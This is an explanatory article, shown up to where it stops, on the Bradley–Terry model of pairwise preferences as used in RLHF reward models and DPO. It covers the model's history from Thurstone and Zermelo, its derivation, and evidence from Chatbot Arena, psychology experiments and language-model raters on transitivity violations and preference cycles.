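# The Bradley–Terry preference model in reward learning, and how rater drift, context effects and multi-attribute trade-offs break it

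## How pairwise comparisons become a reward model

The Bradley–Terry model gives every item a score, and the difference between two items' scores determines the probability that one beats the other. Statisticians have used it to rank chess players, sports teams, wines and scientific journals. In machine learning, the items are usually answers from a language model, and a rater (a person or, in some set-ups, another language model) judges which of two answers is better. Developers collect many such judgements and use them to train a reward model. This is a neural network that gives each answer a score and learns to predict which answers raters will choose. Developers then train the language model to write answers that score highly. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and RLHF pipelines typically model raters' comparisons with Bradley–Terry (Xing 2026,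 *Attention Limited Reward Learning*).

Much of the Bradley–Terry model's appeal is that it takes only one line of algebra. It also relies on a theory of how people choose, and developers' interpretation of the reward is correct only as far as that theory holds.

### Why raters compare answers

Absolute scores, say from 1 to 10, are difficult to use because raters disagree about what a 7 means. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained simulated robots and Atari game players from people's judgements of short video clips. They chose comparisons mainly because people found it much easier to give consistent comparisons than consistent absolute scores, though they didn't quantify the difference. They also replaced the human rater with a program that had access to the true reward, and fitted the reward model once to its comparisons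 and once to the true reward totals. Comparisons worked much better on the robotics tasks, probably because the size of the rewards varied a great deal, which made direct regression hard. On the Atari games, neither kind of label was consistently better.

The case for using comparisons instead of absolute scores gets stronger as the number of raters grows. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Chatbot Arena*, gathered votes on language models from about 90,000 people and reasoned that so many strangers were unlikely to follow one grading rubric. Later votes from the same website support this. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, looked at pairs of models that had not changed and found that raters' absolute standard shifted while their relative judgement stayed stable. The share of "both are bad" verdicts rose through 2024, but the stronger model's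 share of the decisive votes stayed flat.

The label "A is better" doesn't record how much better A is, or whether A is any good. Raters also disagree about which option is better. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) trained InstructGPT, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 that follows instructions, on comparisons from about 40 contractors, who agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. When Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) compared summaries themselves for *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, they agreed with each other 73% of the time. Any workable model of such data has to allow for disagreement. Bradley–Terry also uses how often raters disagree to estimate the size of the gap between two scores.

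### From handwriting to chess to choice

In *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), the psychologist Louis L. Thurstone set out to measure qualities that have no physical scale, such as the excellence of handwriting. An observer who compares the same two specimens twice may judge them differently. Thurstone concluded that each specimen produces an impression that fluctuates from one look to the next, and that the observer picks the specimen whose impression is higher at that moment. The fluctuations reverse the order more often when the specimens lie closer together on the observer's scale, so the proportion of reversals measures the distance between them.

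Thurstone's law in full is

$$S_1 - S_2 = x_{12}\sqrt{\sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2-2r\sigma_1\sigma_2}$$

Here $S_1$ and $S_2$ are the scale values of the two specimens, $x_{12}$ is the observed proportion of wins converted into units of the normal curve, $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$ measure how much the impression of each specimen fluctuates, and $r$ is the correlation between the two fluctuations. With a separate $r$ for every pair, the equations always have more unknowns than data, so Thurstone worked through five cases of increasing simplicity. The simplest, Case V, which he thought suitable for "rather coarse scaling", gives every specimen the same $\sigma$ and sets every $r$ to zero.

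Bradley–Terry is Thurstone's Case V with a slightly different noise curve, and his reservations also apply to it. He wrote that a generous mood raises an observer's impressions of both specimens, while contrast between the specimens pushes the impressions apart, and that either effect makes the two impressions correlated. He considered it safe for practical purposes to pool many observers, provided the group was not split by "prejudices for or against particular elements of the specimen". A reward model fitted to the labels of forty contractors, or of ninety thousand visitors to a website, depends on the same condition.

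The mathematician Ernst Zermelo arrived at the formula while trying to rank chess players in tournaments where some pairs had met more often than others. He gave each player a positive strength, set A's chance of beating B to A's strength divided by the sum of the two strengths, and looked for the strengths that made the actual results most probable. His paper came out in 1929 (some date it to 1928). Glickman, in *Introductory note to 1928*, calls it far ahead of its time and says the field was mostly dormant for about the next 25 years.

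Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry independently formulated the same model in 1952. The note *Was the Rasch model Almost the Zermelo model?* quotes their advice to compare items by the logarithms of their strengths, because the logarithms lie on a linear scale. Machine learning now calls these logarithms scores or rewards. In 1959 the psychologist R. Duncan Luce derived the same ratio from an axiom about choice among any number of options. The axiom implies that the odds between two options do not depend on what else is available, a property called the independence of irrelevant alternatives, which a later section covers.

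### The formula

Write $s_A$ for the score of answer A and $s_B$ for the score of answer B. The model sets

$$P(A \text{ beats } B)=\frac{e^{s_A}}{e^{s_A}+e^{s_B}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(s_A-s_B)}}=\sigma(s_A-s_B)$$

where $\sigma$, from here on, is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. Take three answers A, B and C with scores 2, 1 and 0. A leads B by 1, and $\sigma(1)=0.731$, so raters should prefer A to B 73.1% of the time. A leads C by 2, and $\sigma(2)=0.881$. B leads C by 1, which gives 0.731 again. Two answers with equal scores split the votes evenly.

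The same statement is often easier to use in log odds, the logarithm of the ratio of an outcome's probability to the probability of its opposite. Under Bradley–Terry, the log odds that A beats B are $s_A-s_B$. A lead of 1 means odds of about 2.7 to 1, and a lead of 2 means odds of about 7.4 to 1, because adding leads multiplies the odds. The Elo system for chess ratings uses the same model in different units. A gap of 400 Elo points means odds of 10 to 1, so one unit of score equals about 174 Elo points.

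The formula uses only the differences between scores, so scores of 102, 101 and 100 predict the same choices as 2, 1 and 0. In reward learning, raters compare only answers to the same prompt, so the rewards can be shifted by a different amount for each prompt without changing any predicted choice, as Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) note in *Direct Preference Optimization*. Comparisons alone therefore cannot show whether a reward of 3 on one prompt is better than a reward of 2 on another, and a pair of excellent answers can produce the same data as a pair of dreadful ones. Developers fix the zero point afterwards by convention. Ouyang and colleagues shifted the rewards so that answers written by their contractors averaged zero, and Stiennon and colleagues did the same with the human-written summaries in their dataset.

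Doubling the scores to 4, 2 and 0 raises the probability that A beats B from 0.731 to 0.881. The size of a score gap therefore depends on how reliably raters tell the answers apart, as well as on the answers themselves. If the same raters were in a hurry and picked A over B only 60% of the time, the fitted gap would shrink from 1 to 0.41, although neither answer had changed.

### Where the logistic curve comes from

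Thurstone's model of fluctuating impressions leads to this formula if the fluctuations follow a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve used to describe the largest of many random values. Suppose a rater's impressions of A and B are $s_A+\varepsilon_A$ and $s_B+\varepsilon_B$, and the rater picks the option with the higher value. Suppose also that $\varepsilon_A$ and $\varepsilon_B$ are independent draws from the standard Gumbel distribution, so the probability that each falls below $t$ is $\exp(-e^{-t})$.

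Write $d=s_A-s_B$. A wins whenever $\varepsilon_B<\varepsilon_A+d$. If $\varepsilon_A$ happens to equal $t$, that has probability $\exp(-e^{-(t+d)})$. Averaging over all values of $t$, each weighted by the Gumbel density $e^{-t}\exp(-e^{-t})$, gives

$$P(A \text{ beats } B)=\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} e^{-t}\exp\!\left(-e^{-t}(1+e^{-d})\right)dt$$

The substitution $z=e^{-t}$ turns this into an elementary integral:

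$$\int_0^{\infty} e^{-z(1+e^{-d})}\,dz=\frac{1}{1+e^{-d}}$$

which is the Bradley–Terry probability.

No psychological finding specifically supports Gumbel noise, but the choice matters little. Normal noise gives Thurstone's Case V, which is hard to distinguish from the logistic version in practice. If A beats B and B beats C with probability 0.731 each, the logistic version predicts that A beats C with probability 0.881, and the normal version predicts 0.891. The derivation's other assumptions matter far more. It assumes that every answer has a fixed score and that the noise is drawn afresh for each comparison, is independent between the two answers, and has the same spread for all answers. A joke that some raters love and others find tasteless surely varies more in perceived quality than a plain statement of fact, but the formula has no term for that difference.

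### Fitting the reward model and training against it

Language-model training with a reward model has three stages, which Stiennon and colleagues described for summaries of Reddit posts. Researchers collect comparisons, fit a reward model to them, and then optimise the language model against that reward model.

Researchers can collect comparisons by showing a rater two answers at a time, but Ouyang and colleagues sped this up by having contractors rank between 4 and 9 answers to the same prompt. A ranking of $K$ answers contains $K(K-1)/2$ pairs, so each ranking supplies between 6 and 36 comparisons. These pairs are strongly related. When the team shuffled them into the dataset as separate observations, the reward model overfitted after a single pass, so they processed all pairs from one ranking together. Pairs from one ranking also can't form an inconsistent cycle, such as A over B, B over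 C and C over A, even if the rater would have produced one when judging the pairs separately.

To build the reward model, developers take a language model, remove the last layer, which outputs words, and attach one that outputs a single number $r(x,y)$ for answer $y$ to prompt $x$. Let $y_w$ be the answer the rater preferred and $y_l$ the other one. According to Bradley–Terry, the probability of the choice the rater actually made is $\sigma(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l))$. Maximum likelihood, the method Zermelo applied to chess, picks the network that makes the whole set of recorded choices as probable as possible. Taking logarithms and reversing the sign gives a quantity to minimise, the negative log-likelihood:

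$$L(r)=-\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)\right]$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over the dataset.

The loss on a comparison is 0.313 if the preferred answer leads by 1, 0.693 if the two scores are level, and 1.313 if the other answer leads by 1. Each comparison raises the preferred answer's score and lowers the other's, with a gradient equal in size to the probability that the reward model had assigned to the opposite choice, so unexpected labels have the largest effect. If many raters judge the same pair, their effects balance when the predicted probability equals the observed share. If 73 of 100 raters prefer A, the best-fitting lead is $\ln(73/27)=0.99$. If all 100 prefer A, no finite lead minimizes the loss, and the scores move apart until some other limit on the training stops them.

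The reward gap therefore measures how lopsided the vote is, and nothing in the loss reflects how much the difference matters. Correcting an obvious typo might win the votes of 95% of raters and produce a gap of 2.9, while removing a serious error that most raters overlook might win 55% and produce a gap of 0.2.

Christiano and colleagues adjusted the formula by assuming a 10% chance that the rater answers at random, which turns the predicted probability into $0.9\,\sigma(d)+0.05$ and caps it at 0.95. They reasoned that people make slips at a steady rate even when one option is far better, whereas under the plain logistic curve the error rate falls to zero. They also let raters mark two clips as impossible to compare, and left those pairs out of the data. The loss in the two later language-model papers has no allowance for random answers.

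A chess rating is estimated from a player's many games, but a given answer appears in only a handful of comparisons, so the network must predict a new answer's score from its text. Ouyang and colleagues tested how well reward models predict the choices of people whose comparisons they weren't trained on. They divided their contractors into five groups, trained on four and predicted the fifth. The reward models matched the choices of contractors they had trained on 72.4% of the time and those of the held-out group 69.6% of the time, not far from the rate at which contractors agreed with one another.

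In the last stage the reward becomes a target. Developers adjust the language model, written $\pi$, to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\left(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\right)$$

where the average now runs over answers that $\pi$ itself writes. $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the language model as it stood before this stage. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the new model's probabilities have moved from the old ones, and $\beta$ sets the price of moving. Stiennon and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty: it keeps the model from collapsing onto a single kind of answer, and it keeps the answers close to the kind that the reward model saw in training.

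The results were good enough to make the method standard. Summaries from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way beat the human-written reference summaries in 61% of comparisons, against 43% for a model roughly ten times larger that had only learned to imitate human-written summaries. Contractors preferred InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. Despite Bradley–Terry's flaws as psychology, a reward fitted with it contains a great deal of usable signal. Still, the last stage relies on the reward values more than the comparisons can justify. Because it maximises the average reward, it treats a language model that scores 2 half the time and 0 the other half as equal to one that always scores 1, though none of the raters' choices bear on whether the two are equally good.

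### Direct preference optimization keeps the same assumption

Rafailov and colleagues introduced direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the language model on the comparisons themselves, without a separate reward model. A short derivation shows that DPO still relies on the Bradley–Terry assumption.

For any reward $r$, the objective of the last stage has an exact solution. Define

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

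where $Z(x)$ is whatever constant makes the probabilities of all possible answers to prompt $x$ add up to 1. For a single prompt, the objective then equals $\beta\log Z(x)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi^*)$. Only the second term depends on $\pi$, and it is largest, at zero, when $\pi=\pi^*$. The best language model is therefore the old one with every answer reweighted by the exponential of its reward. The reweighting can be fierce. With $\beta=0.1$, a lead of 1 in the score multiplies the odds of writing A over B by $e^{10}$, about 22,000.

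Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

Nobody can compute $Z(x)$ in practice, since it is a sum over every possible answer. But it depends on the prompt alone, and Bradley–Terry uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so it cancels. Putting the remaining terms into the reward-model loss yields the DPO loss, in which $\pi$ is now the language model in training:

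$$L(\pi)=-\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

This is the earlier loss with a log ratio of probabilities in place of the score. Rafailov and colleagues describe the procedure as equivalent to fitting a reparametrised Bradley–Terry model. In *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, a survey of later methods, Raheja and Pochhi (2026) likewise observe that DPO removes the reward model but still reduces pairwise preferences to one value per answer. They also class two popular successors, SimPO and GRPO, as Bradley–Terry methods. The exceptions they list include KTO, which learns from "good" or "bad" labels on single answers.

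### Chatbot Arena

Much of the evidence in later sections comes from Chatbot Arena, a public website that opened in spring 2023. A visitor writes a prompt, reads answers from two language models, and learns the models' names only after voting. The visitor can vote that A is better, that B is better, that they tie, or that both are bad. The operators fit a Bradley–Terry model to the votes and publish the ratings as a leaderboard. According to *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), they had collected more than 3 million votes by then.

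### The cycle-sum condition

Arena scores whole language models rather than single answers, so the same two models can be compared hundreds or thousands of times. These repeated comparisons make it possible to estimate each pair's win probability directly and to check whether any set of scores could have produced all of those probabilities.

The test follows from the log odds. Under Bradley–Terry, the log odds of A over B, B over C and C over A are $s_A-s_B$, $s_B-s_C$ and $s_C-s_A$, which add up to zero. This total is called the cycle sum, and it must be zero around a loop of any length. Xing also proves the converse. If the comparisons connect all the items, every probability lies strictly between 0 and 1, and the cycle sum is zero around every loop, then a single set of scores reproduces every probability exactly. These scores are unique up to an added constant. They can be found by giving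 one item the score 0 and moving from item to item, adding the log odds of each new item over the previous one. Because the cycle sums are zero, every route to an item gives it the same score.

Suppose A beats B with probability 0.7 and B beats C with probability 0.7. Each has log odds of $\ln(0.7/0.3)=0.847$, so the model requires log odds of 1.695 for A over C, which is a probability of 0.845. Now suppose raters actually prefer A to C 75% of the time, with log odds of 1.099. The cycle sum is $0.847+0.847-1.099=0.596$ rather than zero, so no scores fit all three probabilities. The majority preferences are still transitive, since most raters prefer A to B, B to C and A to C. The probabilities even satisfy the strictest of the usual stochastic transitivity conditions, which the next section defines. Raheja and Pochhi correctly list transitivity among the assumptions of Bradley–Terry, but the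 model also fixes the exact probability for A over C once the other two are known.

Maximum likelihood can still fit the model to votes that fail the condition. With equal numbers of votes on the three pairs, it gives adjacent scores 0.66 apart, which predict 0.66, 0.66 and 0.79 where raters gave 0.70, 0.70 and 0.75. All three predictions are slightly off, but one can't detect this from the fitted scores alone. Chiang and colleagues note that their error bars stay valid in such a case if one reads the scores as the closest Bradley–Terry approximation to the votes.

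Detecting a misfit of this size takes many votes per pair. With 100 votes on each pair, the standard error of the cycle sum is about 0.39, so a sum of 0.596 could easily be chance. With 400 votes per pair, the standard error falls to 0.19, and the violation is clear. A training set with one label per pair does not allow this check on any single loop.

Anyone who trains on the Bradley–Terry loss, with a separate reward model or through DPO, assumes four things about raters. First, their choices come from one consistent score per answer, so the log odds sum to zero around any loop of comparisons, such as A over B, B over C and C over A. Second, the odds between two answers don't depend on which other answers are available or how the pair is presented. Third, the scores don't change over time. Son, Bankes and colleagues (2025), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, find this assumption in both standard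 reward modelling and DPO. Fourth, one number can represent every quality raters care about, so they weigh accuracy against tone in the same way whichever two answers they compare.

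## Transitivity and cycles in comparison data

The assumption that each answer has one consistent score can fail mildly, as in the earlier example of 70%, 70% and 75%, where the majorities still agree on one order. It fails more seriously when most raters prefer A to B, most prefer B to C and most prefer C to A, because no set of scores can rank the three answers in agreement with every majority. Researchers grade the cases in between with a family of conditions called stochastic transitivity.

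### Weak, moderate and strong stochastic transitivity

Suppose raters prefer A to B with probability 0.7 and B to C with probability 0.6. Each transitivity condition sets a minimum for the probability that they prefer A to C, while the Bradley–Terry model gives its exact value.

| Condition | Probability of A over C | In this example |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | at least one half | at least 0.5 |
| Moderate | at least the smaller of the other two | at least 0.6 |
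| Strong | at least the larger of the other two | at least 0.7 |
| Bradley–Terry | log odds equal to the sum of the other two | exactly 0.778 |

If raters choose A over C 55% of the time, their choices satisfy only weak stochastic transitivity. At 65%, they also satisfy moderate stochastic transitivity. At 75%, they satisfy strong stochastic transitivity as well, but the Bradley–Terry model still doesn't fit. Below 50%, the majority preferences form a cycle.

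Bradley–Terry implies strong stochastic transitivity because the log odds of A beating C are the sum of the log odds of A beating B and of B beating C. If neither of these is negative, their sum is at least as large as the larger one. Strong stochastic transitivity also holds in any other model where the probability of winning depends only on the score difference and rises with it, including Thurstone's Case V. A violation therefore rules out all of these models, whatever curve they use to map score differences to probabilities.

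A violation of strong stochastic transitivity doesn't rule out a single ranking. Suppose raters compare two plain factual answers, A and B, and a joke, C, that divides opinion. Their average qualities are 1, 0.5 and 0, and raters' impressions have a standard deviation of 0.5 for A and B and 2 for C. By Thurstone's law with uncorrelated impressions, raters prefer A to B 76% of the time, B to C 60% of the time and A to C 69% of the time. Strong transitivity requires the last figure to be at least 76%. Yet the ranking A, B, C agrees with every majority, and the only departure from Case V is that impressions of C vary more.

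### Cycles that arise by chance

A cycle in raw verdicts is weak evidence against Bradley–Terry, because a rater who follows the model exactly will still produce some. If answers A, B and C have scores of 2, 1 and 0 and the rater compares each pair once, the probability of picking A over B, B over C and C over A is 0.731 × 0.731 × 0.119, or 6.4%. The reverse cycle is equally likely, so about 12.7% of such triples contain a cycle. If the three answers are equally good, the figure is 25%.

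Under the Bradley–Terry model, a cycle is equally likely to run in either direction. The log-odds around the loop sum to zero, so the product of the choice probabilities is the same both ways. A rater who systematically departs from the model makes one direction more common. To show that cycles reflect more than noise, researchers can repeat each comparison enough times to estimate its probability, or check whether cycles occur more often, or favor one direction more strongly, than a transitive model predicts.

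### One person choosing in a circle

Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, set out to produce reliable cycles in individual people's choices. He started with a hypothetical employer who cares most about intelligence but knows the tests are unreliable, and so treats a difference of 3 points or less as a tie and chooses the more experienced candidate. Suppose three candidates score 120, 122 and 124, and experience decreases as the score rises. The first beats the second and the second beats the third on experience, but the third beats the first on intelligence, so the choices form a cycle even though each is defensible.

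Tversky designed five gambles to trigger this rule. Gamble *a* paid \$5.00 with probability 7/24. Each later gamble paid 25 cents less and won slightly more often, down to gamble *e*, which paid \$4.00 with probability 11/24. The cards showed the payoffs as numbers but the probabilities only as sectors of a disc, so differences between neighbouring gambles were easy to see in payoff but hard to see in probability. Tversky expected people to choose by payoff between neighbours and by probability between gambles far apart.

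Tversky (1969) tested whether preference cycles can occur, not how common they are, so he screened 18 Harvard undergraduates and kept the eight whose first choices fitted the predicted pattern. Over five weekly sessions, each judged every pair of gambles 20 times, with other gambles mixed in to make earlier choices harder to remember. Six of the eight violated weak stochastic transitivity, five of them significantly at the 5% level, and every violation was in the predicted direction.

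One student chose *a* over *b* 75% of the time, *b* over *c* 85%, *c* over *d* 80% and *d* over *e* 85%. Bradley–Terry gives each gamble a single score, so adding the log odds of these choices would predict *a* over *e* 99.7% of the time, but the student chose *a* only 15% of the time. The effect also depended on the spacing of the gambles. Among 36 new students, 13 met the screening criterion with the original set, but only 6 did when Tversky widened the gaps in probability, and 8 when he narrowed the gaps in payoff.

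*Transitivity of Preferences* (Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, 2011) disputes the claim, which psychologists made for decades, that cycles in choice data prove people's preferences can be intransitive. In its example, a student meets an adviser three days a week and offers a choice of two places each time. Over the year the adviser picks A over B, B over C, and C over A, each two thirds of the time. The adviser teaches in a different building each day and always picks the closer place. From closest to farthest, the places are A, B, C on one day, B, C, A on another, and C, A, B on the third. The adviser's preferences are transitive at every moment, and the cycle appears only when the choices from different days are added up.

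In a mixture model of this kind, a person holds some strict ordering at each moment, and the ordering changes over time. The model can be tested because any one ordering agrees with at most two of the statements "A over B", "B over C" and "C over A", so under any mixture of orderings the three probabilities can add up to no more than 2. The first adviser's probabilities add up to exactly 2. A second adviser chooses A over B 90% of the time, B over C 90% and C over A 30%. These add up to 2.1, which no mixture of orderings can produce, yet the second adviser satisfies weak stochastic transitivity and the first doesn't. Testing for weak stochastic transitivity therefore doesn't show whether a person's preferences are transitive.

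Tversky's data look like much weaker evidence against transitivity by this standard. The student above chose *a* over *c* 70% of the time, *c* over *e* 60% and *e* over *a* 85%, for a total of 2.15. With 20 choices per pair, the standard error of that total is about 0.17, so the true total could easily be 2 or less. None of the student's other triples exceeds the limit of 2 by more. Regenwetter and colleagues reanalysed Tversky's data along with those of more than 20 other studies of people and animals, and found violations about as often as a 5% significance test would produce them by chance. According to *Risky decision making*, a later study of the same question, several replications of Tversky's experiment also failed to reproduce his pattern.

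*Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference* (Birnbaum, 2011), a comment on the reanalysis, contrasts the mixture model with one in which a person keeps a single true set of preferences throughout a block of trials. Which model is right matters a good deal for theories of rationality but less for reward learning, because a mixture of orderings also breaks Bradley–Terry. The first adviser's log odds are 0.693 on each pair, so they sum to 2.08 around the cycle. A fitted Bradley–Terry model would give the three places equal scores and predict an even split on every pair.

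Whether better data would help depends on what causes the cycle. If the choices vary with the day of the week, anyone who recorded the day could give the adviser one set of scores per day and predict every choice. But no extra information about the circumstances will help if a rater follows Tversky's threshold rule, because the rule itself produces the cycle.

### Majorities that form a cycle

A group can produce a cycle even if every member has one fixed ordering. The Marquis de Condorcet described the problem in 1785, and three raters are enough to show it:

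- Rater 1 ranks A above B above C.
- Rater 2 ranks B above C above A.
- Rater 3 ranks C above A above B.

Raters 1 and 3 prefer A to B, raters 1 and 2 prefer B to C, and raters 2 and 3 prefer C to A, so each majority is two to one. The numbers are the same as the adviser's, with raters in place of weekdays. Bradley–Terry again gives all three answers the same score, so it can't distinguish this group from one that is indifferent among them.

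In *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) require only that a reward score one answer above another whenever a majority prefers the first, which is a much weaker condition than Bradley–Terry imposes. They prove that, if no pair is tied, such a reward exists if and only if the majority preferences contain no Condorcet cycle. Checking every set of three answers is enough, because in any longer cycle some three of the answers also form a cycle.

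With three answers, such cycles are uncommon. Liu and colleagues simulated random ways of dividing a population among the six possible orderings, and about 6% of the divisions produced a cycle. But more answers mean more chances for a cycle to appear somewhere. For $n$ answers and at least three raters, they prove that

$$P(\text{at least one Condorcet cycle})\ \ge\ 1-c_1e^{-c_2n}$$

where $c_1$ and $c_2$ are positive constants. The probability therefore approaches one exponentially as answers are added.

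The proof assumes that each rater draws a strict ranking of all $n$ answers independently of the other raters. In the simplest version, all rankings are equally likely. The more general version uses Luce's rule, which gives each answer a positive weight. The rater picks a favourite with probability proportional to weight, then picks a second from the remaining answers in the same way, and so on. The weights must stay between two fixed limits however large $n$ is, and the constants in this version depend on those limits and on the number of raters.

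A calculation for three raters and equally likely rankings shows where the exponential comes from. The raters can rank three answers in 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 ways, and 12 of these, or one in 18, give a cycle. If $n$ answers are divided into $n/3$ separate groups of three, the groups are independent, so the chance that none of them contains a cycle is $(17/18)^{n/3}$. The chance of at least one cycle is therefore at least about 44% with 30 answers and at least about 99.7% with 300.

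Liu and colleagues' theorem supports a narrower claim than their conclusion that models trained with RLHF will fail to represent human preferences. Under the Luce rule, the probability that a rater ranks A above B is A's weight divided by the sum of the two weights, which is the Bradley–Terry formula. The population of raters therefore fits Bradley–Terry perfectly, and the cycles appear because a panel of fixed size is a sample from that population. A larger panel's majorities would follow the weights more closely, except among answers whose weights nearly tie. A reward model trained on many raters' votes estimates the population's probabilities, and under the Luce rule it would get them right.

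How often majority preferences cycle in real populations depends on how people's orderings differ. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, analysed human votes on which pedestrian a runaway car should hit and described them with a mixture of three orderings. The first, which accounted for 59% of comparisons, favoured sparing children and pregnant women. The second (26%) tended to favour sparing doctors and executives at their expense. The third (15%) resembled neither.

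Disagreement on this scale is more likely to make Bradley–Terry scores fit the data poorly than to create a Condorcet cycle. If 59% of raters shared one strict ordering, they would win every vote, so no cycle could occur. The size of each majority would still depend on how the other 41% voted, and in general no single set of scores would reproduce all the percentages.

### The test on Chatbot Arena votes

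Xing tested the cycle-sum condition on 57,477 votes from Chatbot Arena, covering 64 language models. He discarded ties, which made up 31% of the votes, and kept pairs of models with at least 100 decisive votes. The largest connected group that remained had 32 models, 74 pairs and 15,001 votes. The Bradley–Terry model fits the 74 log odds with 31 free scores, since one of the 32 scores is fixed at zero, so there are 43 independent cycles on which the condition could fail.

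Xing split the log odds into a part that scores can reproduce and a cyclic remainder that circulates around loops. The remainder made up 4.2% of the total squared size, with each pair weighted by its number of votes. Sampling noise also produces a remainder, so Xing fitted a Bradley–Terry model and generated 2,000 artificial sets of votes from it, with the same number of votes on each pair as in the real data. The cyclic share averaged 2.5% in these sets and exceeded 3.5% in only 5% of them, which gives the observed share a p-value of 0.008. A likelihood-ratio test gives nearly the same result (p = 0.007), so no single set of scores is likely to have generated these votes.

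The misfit is small, however. The best scores lose 0.0034 bits of information per comparison, or about 0.0013 bits after a rough correction for noise. On an evenly matched pair, a 0.0013-bit loss corresponds to a prediction error of about two percentage points. No single loop of three stands out, given how many Xing examined. The evidence comes from the total across all the loops, which can differ from zero without any majority cycle.

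The result remains significant when the minimum number of votes per pair is 50 or 200 instead of 100 (p = 0.046 and 0.008), but it also depends on how ties are counted. When Xing counted each tie as half a win for both sides, the p-value on the same pairs rose to 0.06, and the effect was not significant when sparsely compared pairs were included. Xing plausibly attributes this to dilution by many uninformative votes, but a finding that depends on discarding almost a third of the votes is only moderately strong.

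The finding is also about language models rather than individual answers. Each score in this test summarises a model's performance over many prompts from many visitors, with about 940 votes per model on average. If one model is best at code, another at poetry and a third at history, the mix of prompts can create cycles, as the adviser's weekdays did, even if every visitor judges every prompt by a consistent score. Differences between visitors can also create cycles, as can limited attention, the explanation that Xing's paper develops. We can't distinguish these causes using the votes. Xing adds that the analysis covers only the pairs of models that the website chose to match.

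A reward model scores individual answers, so the most relevant evidence would come from individual people who compare three or more answers to the same prompt. None of these human studies provides it. Tversky's students chose between gambles, and Arena combines votes from different visitors. Ouyang's contractors judged several answers to one prompt, but they ranked them, and a ranking cannot contain a cycle. Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury (2026) assembled 1.3 million human judgements on pairs of long answers in *LFQA-HP-1M*, but they tested only language models for cycles. An experiment like Tversky's would be harder with text, because people would probably remember a distinctive answer by the third time they saw it.

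### Language models as raters

A language model that starts each query afresh doesn't have this problem, and researchers can ask it about the same pair repeatedly. Jahan and colleagues gave three models triples of answers to the same question, with each model at its least random setting. They asked for each verdict three times and took the majority. GPT-4o's verdicts formed a cycle in 4.7% of the triples that could be tested, Llama 4 Scout's in 12.2% and Gemini 2.5 Flash's in 15.3%.

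These rates have no noise baseline. Jahan and colleagues counted only triples in which the first two verdicts form a chain, such as A over B and B over C, so that the third verdict decides whether there is a cycle. Random verdicts would produce a cycle in half of these triples. A rater who follows Bradley–Terry exactly, with scores of 2, 1 and 0 and one verdict per pair, would produce a cycle in about 21%. All three models had lower rates than that. The differences between them may reflect real differences in consistency, but the rates alone don't show that any model lacks a single score for each option.

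In *ELSPR*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2025) report a far higher figure, 67.96% for Qwen2.5-Max, but it measures something different, the share of answers that belong to some group connected by a loop. They collected answers from seven language models to each question, had Qwen2.5-Max compare every pair in both orders, and recorded a tie whenever the verdict changed with the order. One reversed verdict can make all seven answers count as non-transitive, as when a rater orders them perfectly except for preferring the last to the first. Ties raise the share further. If a rater can't separate A from B or B from C but prefers A to C, all three are in a loop, though this pattern is to be expected when differences in quality are small.

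Regenwetter and colleagues had already warned against counting cycles for a similar reason. They describe two ways of ordering the numbers from 0 to 101, each with a single pair reversed. One contains 1 cycle and the other contains 100. Yu and colleagues' results also suggest that cycles matter less than one would expect from their number. They deleted the roughly 20% of Qwen2.5-Max's verdicts that conflicted with a consistent ordering and trained a smaller rater on the rest. Compared with training on all the verdicts, this reduced the share of the smaller rater's answers in cycles from 64.28% to 50.50%, but raised its agreement with human raters only from 66.5% to 67.1%.

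In the most careful test of language-model raters, Chawla and colleagues gave seven open-weight models, with between 7 and 35 billion parameters, four tasks of 50 items each: which of two jokes is funnier, which pedestrian a runaway car should hit, which American city has more people, and which isotope has the longer half-life. Each model judged every pair repeatedly, under four wordings of the prompt and in both orders, with random letters as labels.

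They measure the average shortfall from strong stochastic transitivity. If a model picks A over B 70% of the time, B over C 60% and A over C 55%, the shortfall is 0.15. To estimate the shortfall that noise would produce, they ranked the items by Borda count, which is an item's average share of wins against all the others. They then fitted the best rising curve for predicting the probability of winning from the gap in Borda count, without assuming the curve is logistic, and simulated 1,000 sets of choices from it. The observed shortfall exceeded the simulated one for nearly every combination of model and task.

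Pooling different prompts could have caused this, so they repeated the test separately for each wording and order. The excess was significant at the 5% level or better every time, but its size varied. On the runaway-car task, the typical excess ranged from 0.026 for GPT-OSS 20B to 0.092 for OLMo 3 7B, and on jokes it ranged from 0.011 to 0.058. For Qwen 3.6 35B on city populations it was 0.0002, which was significant only because the noise was so small.

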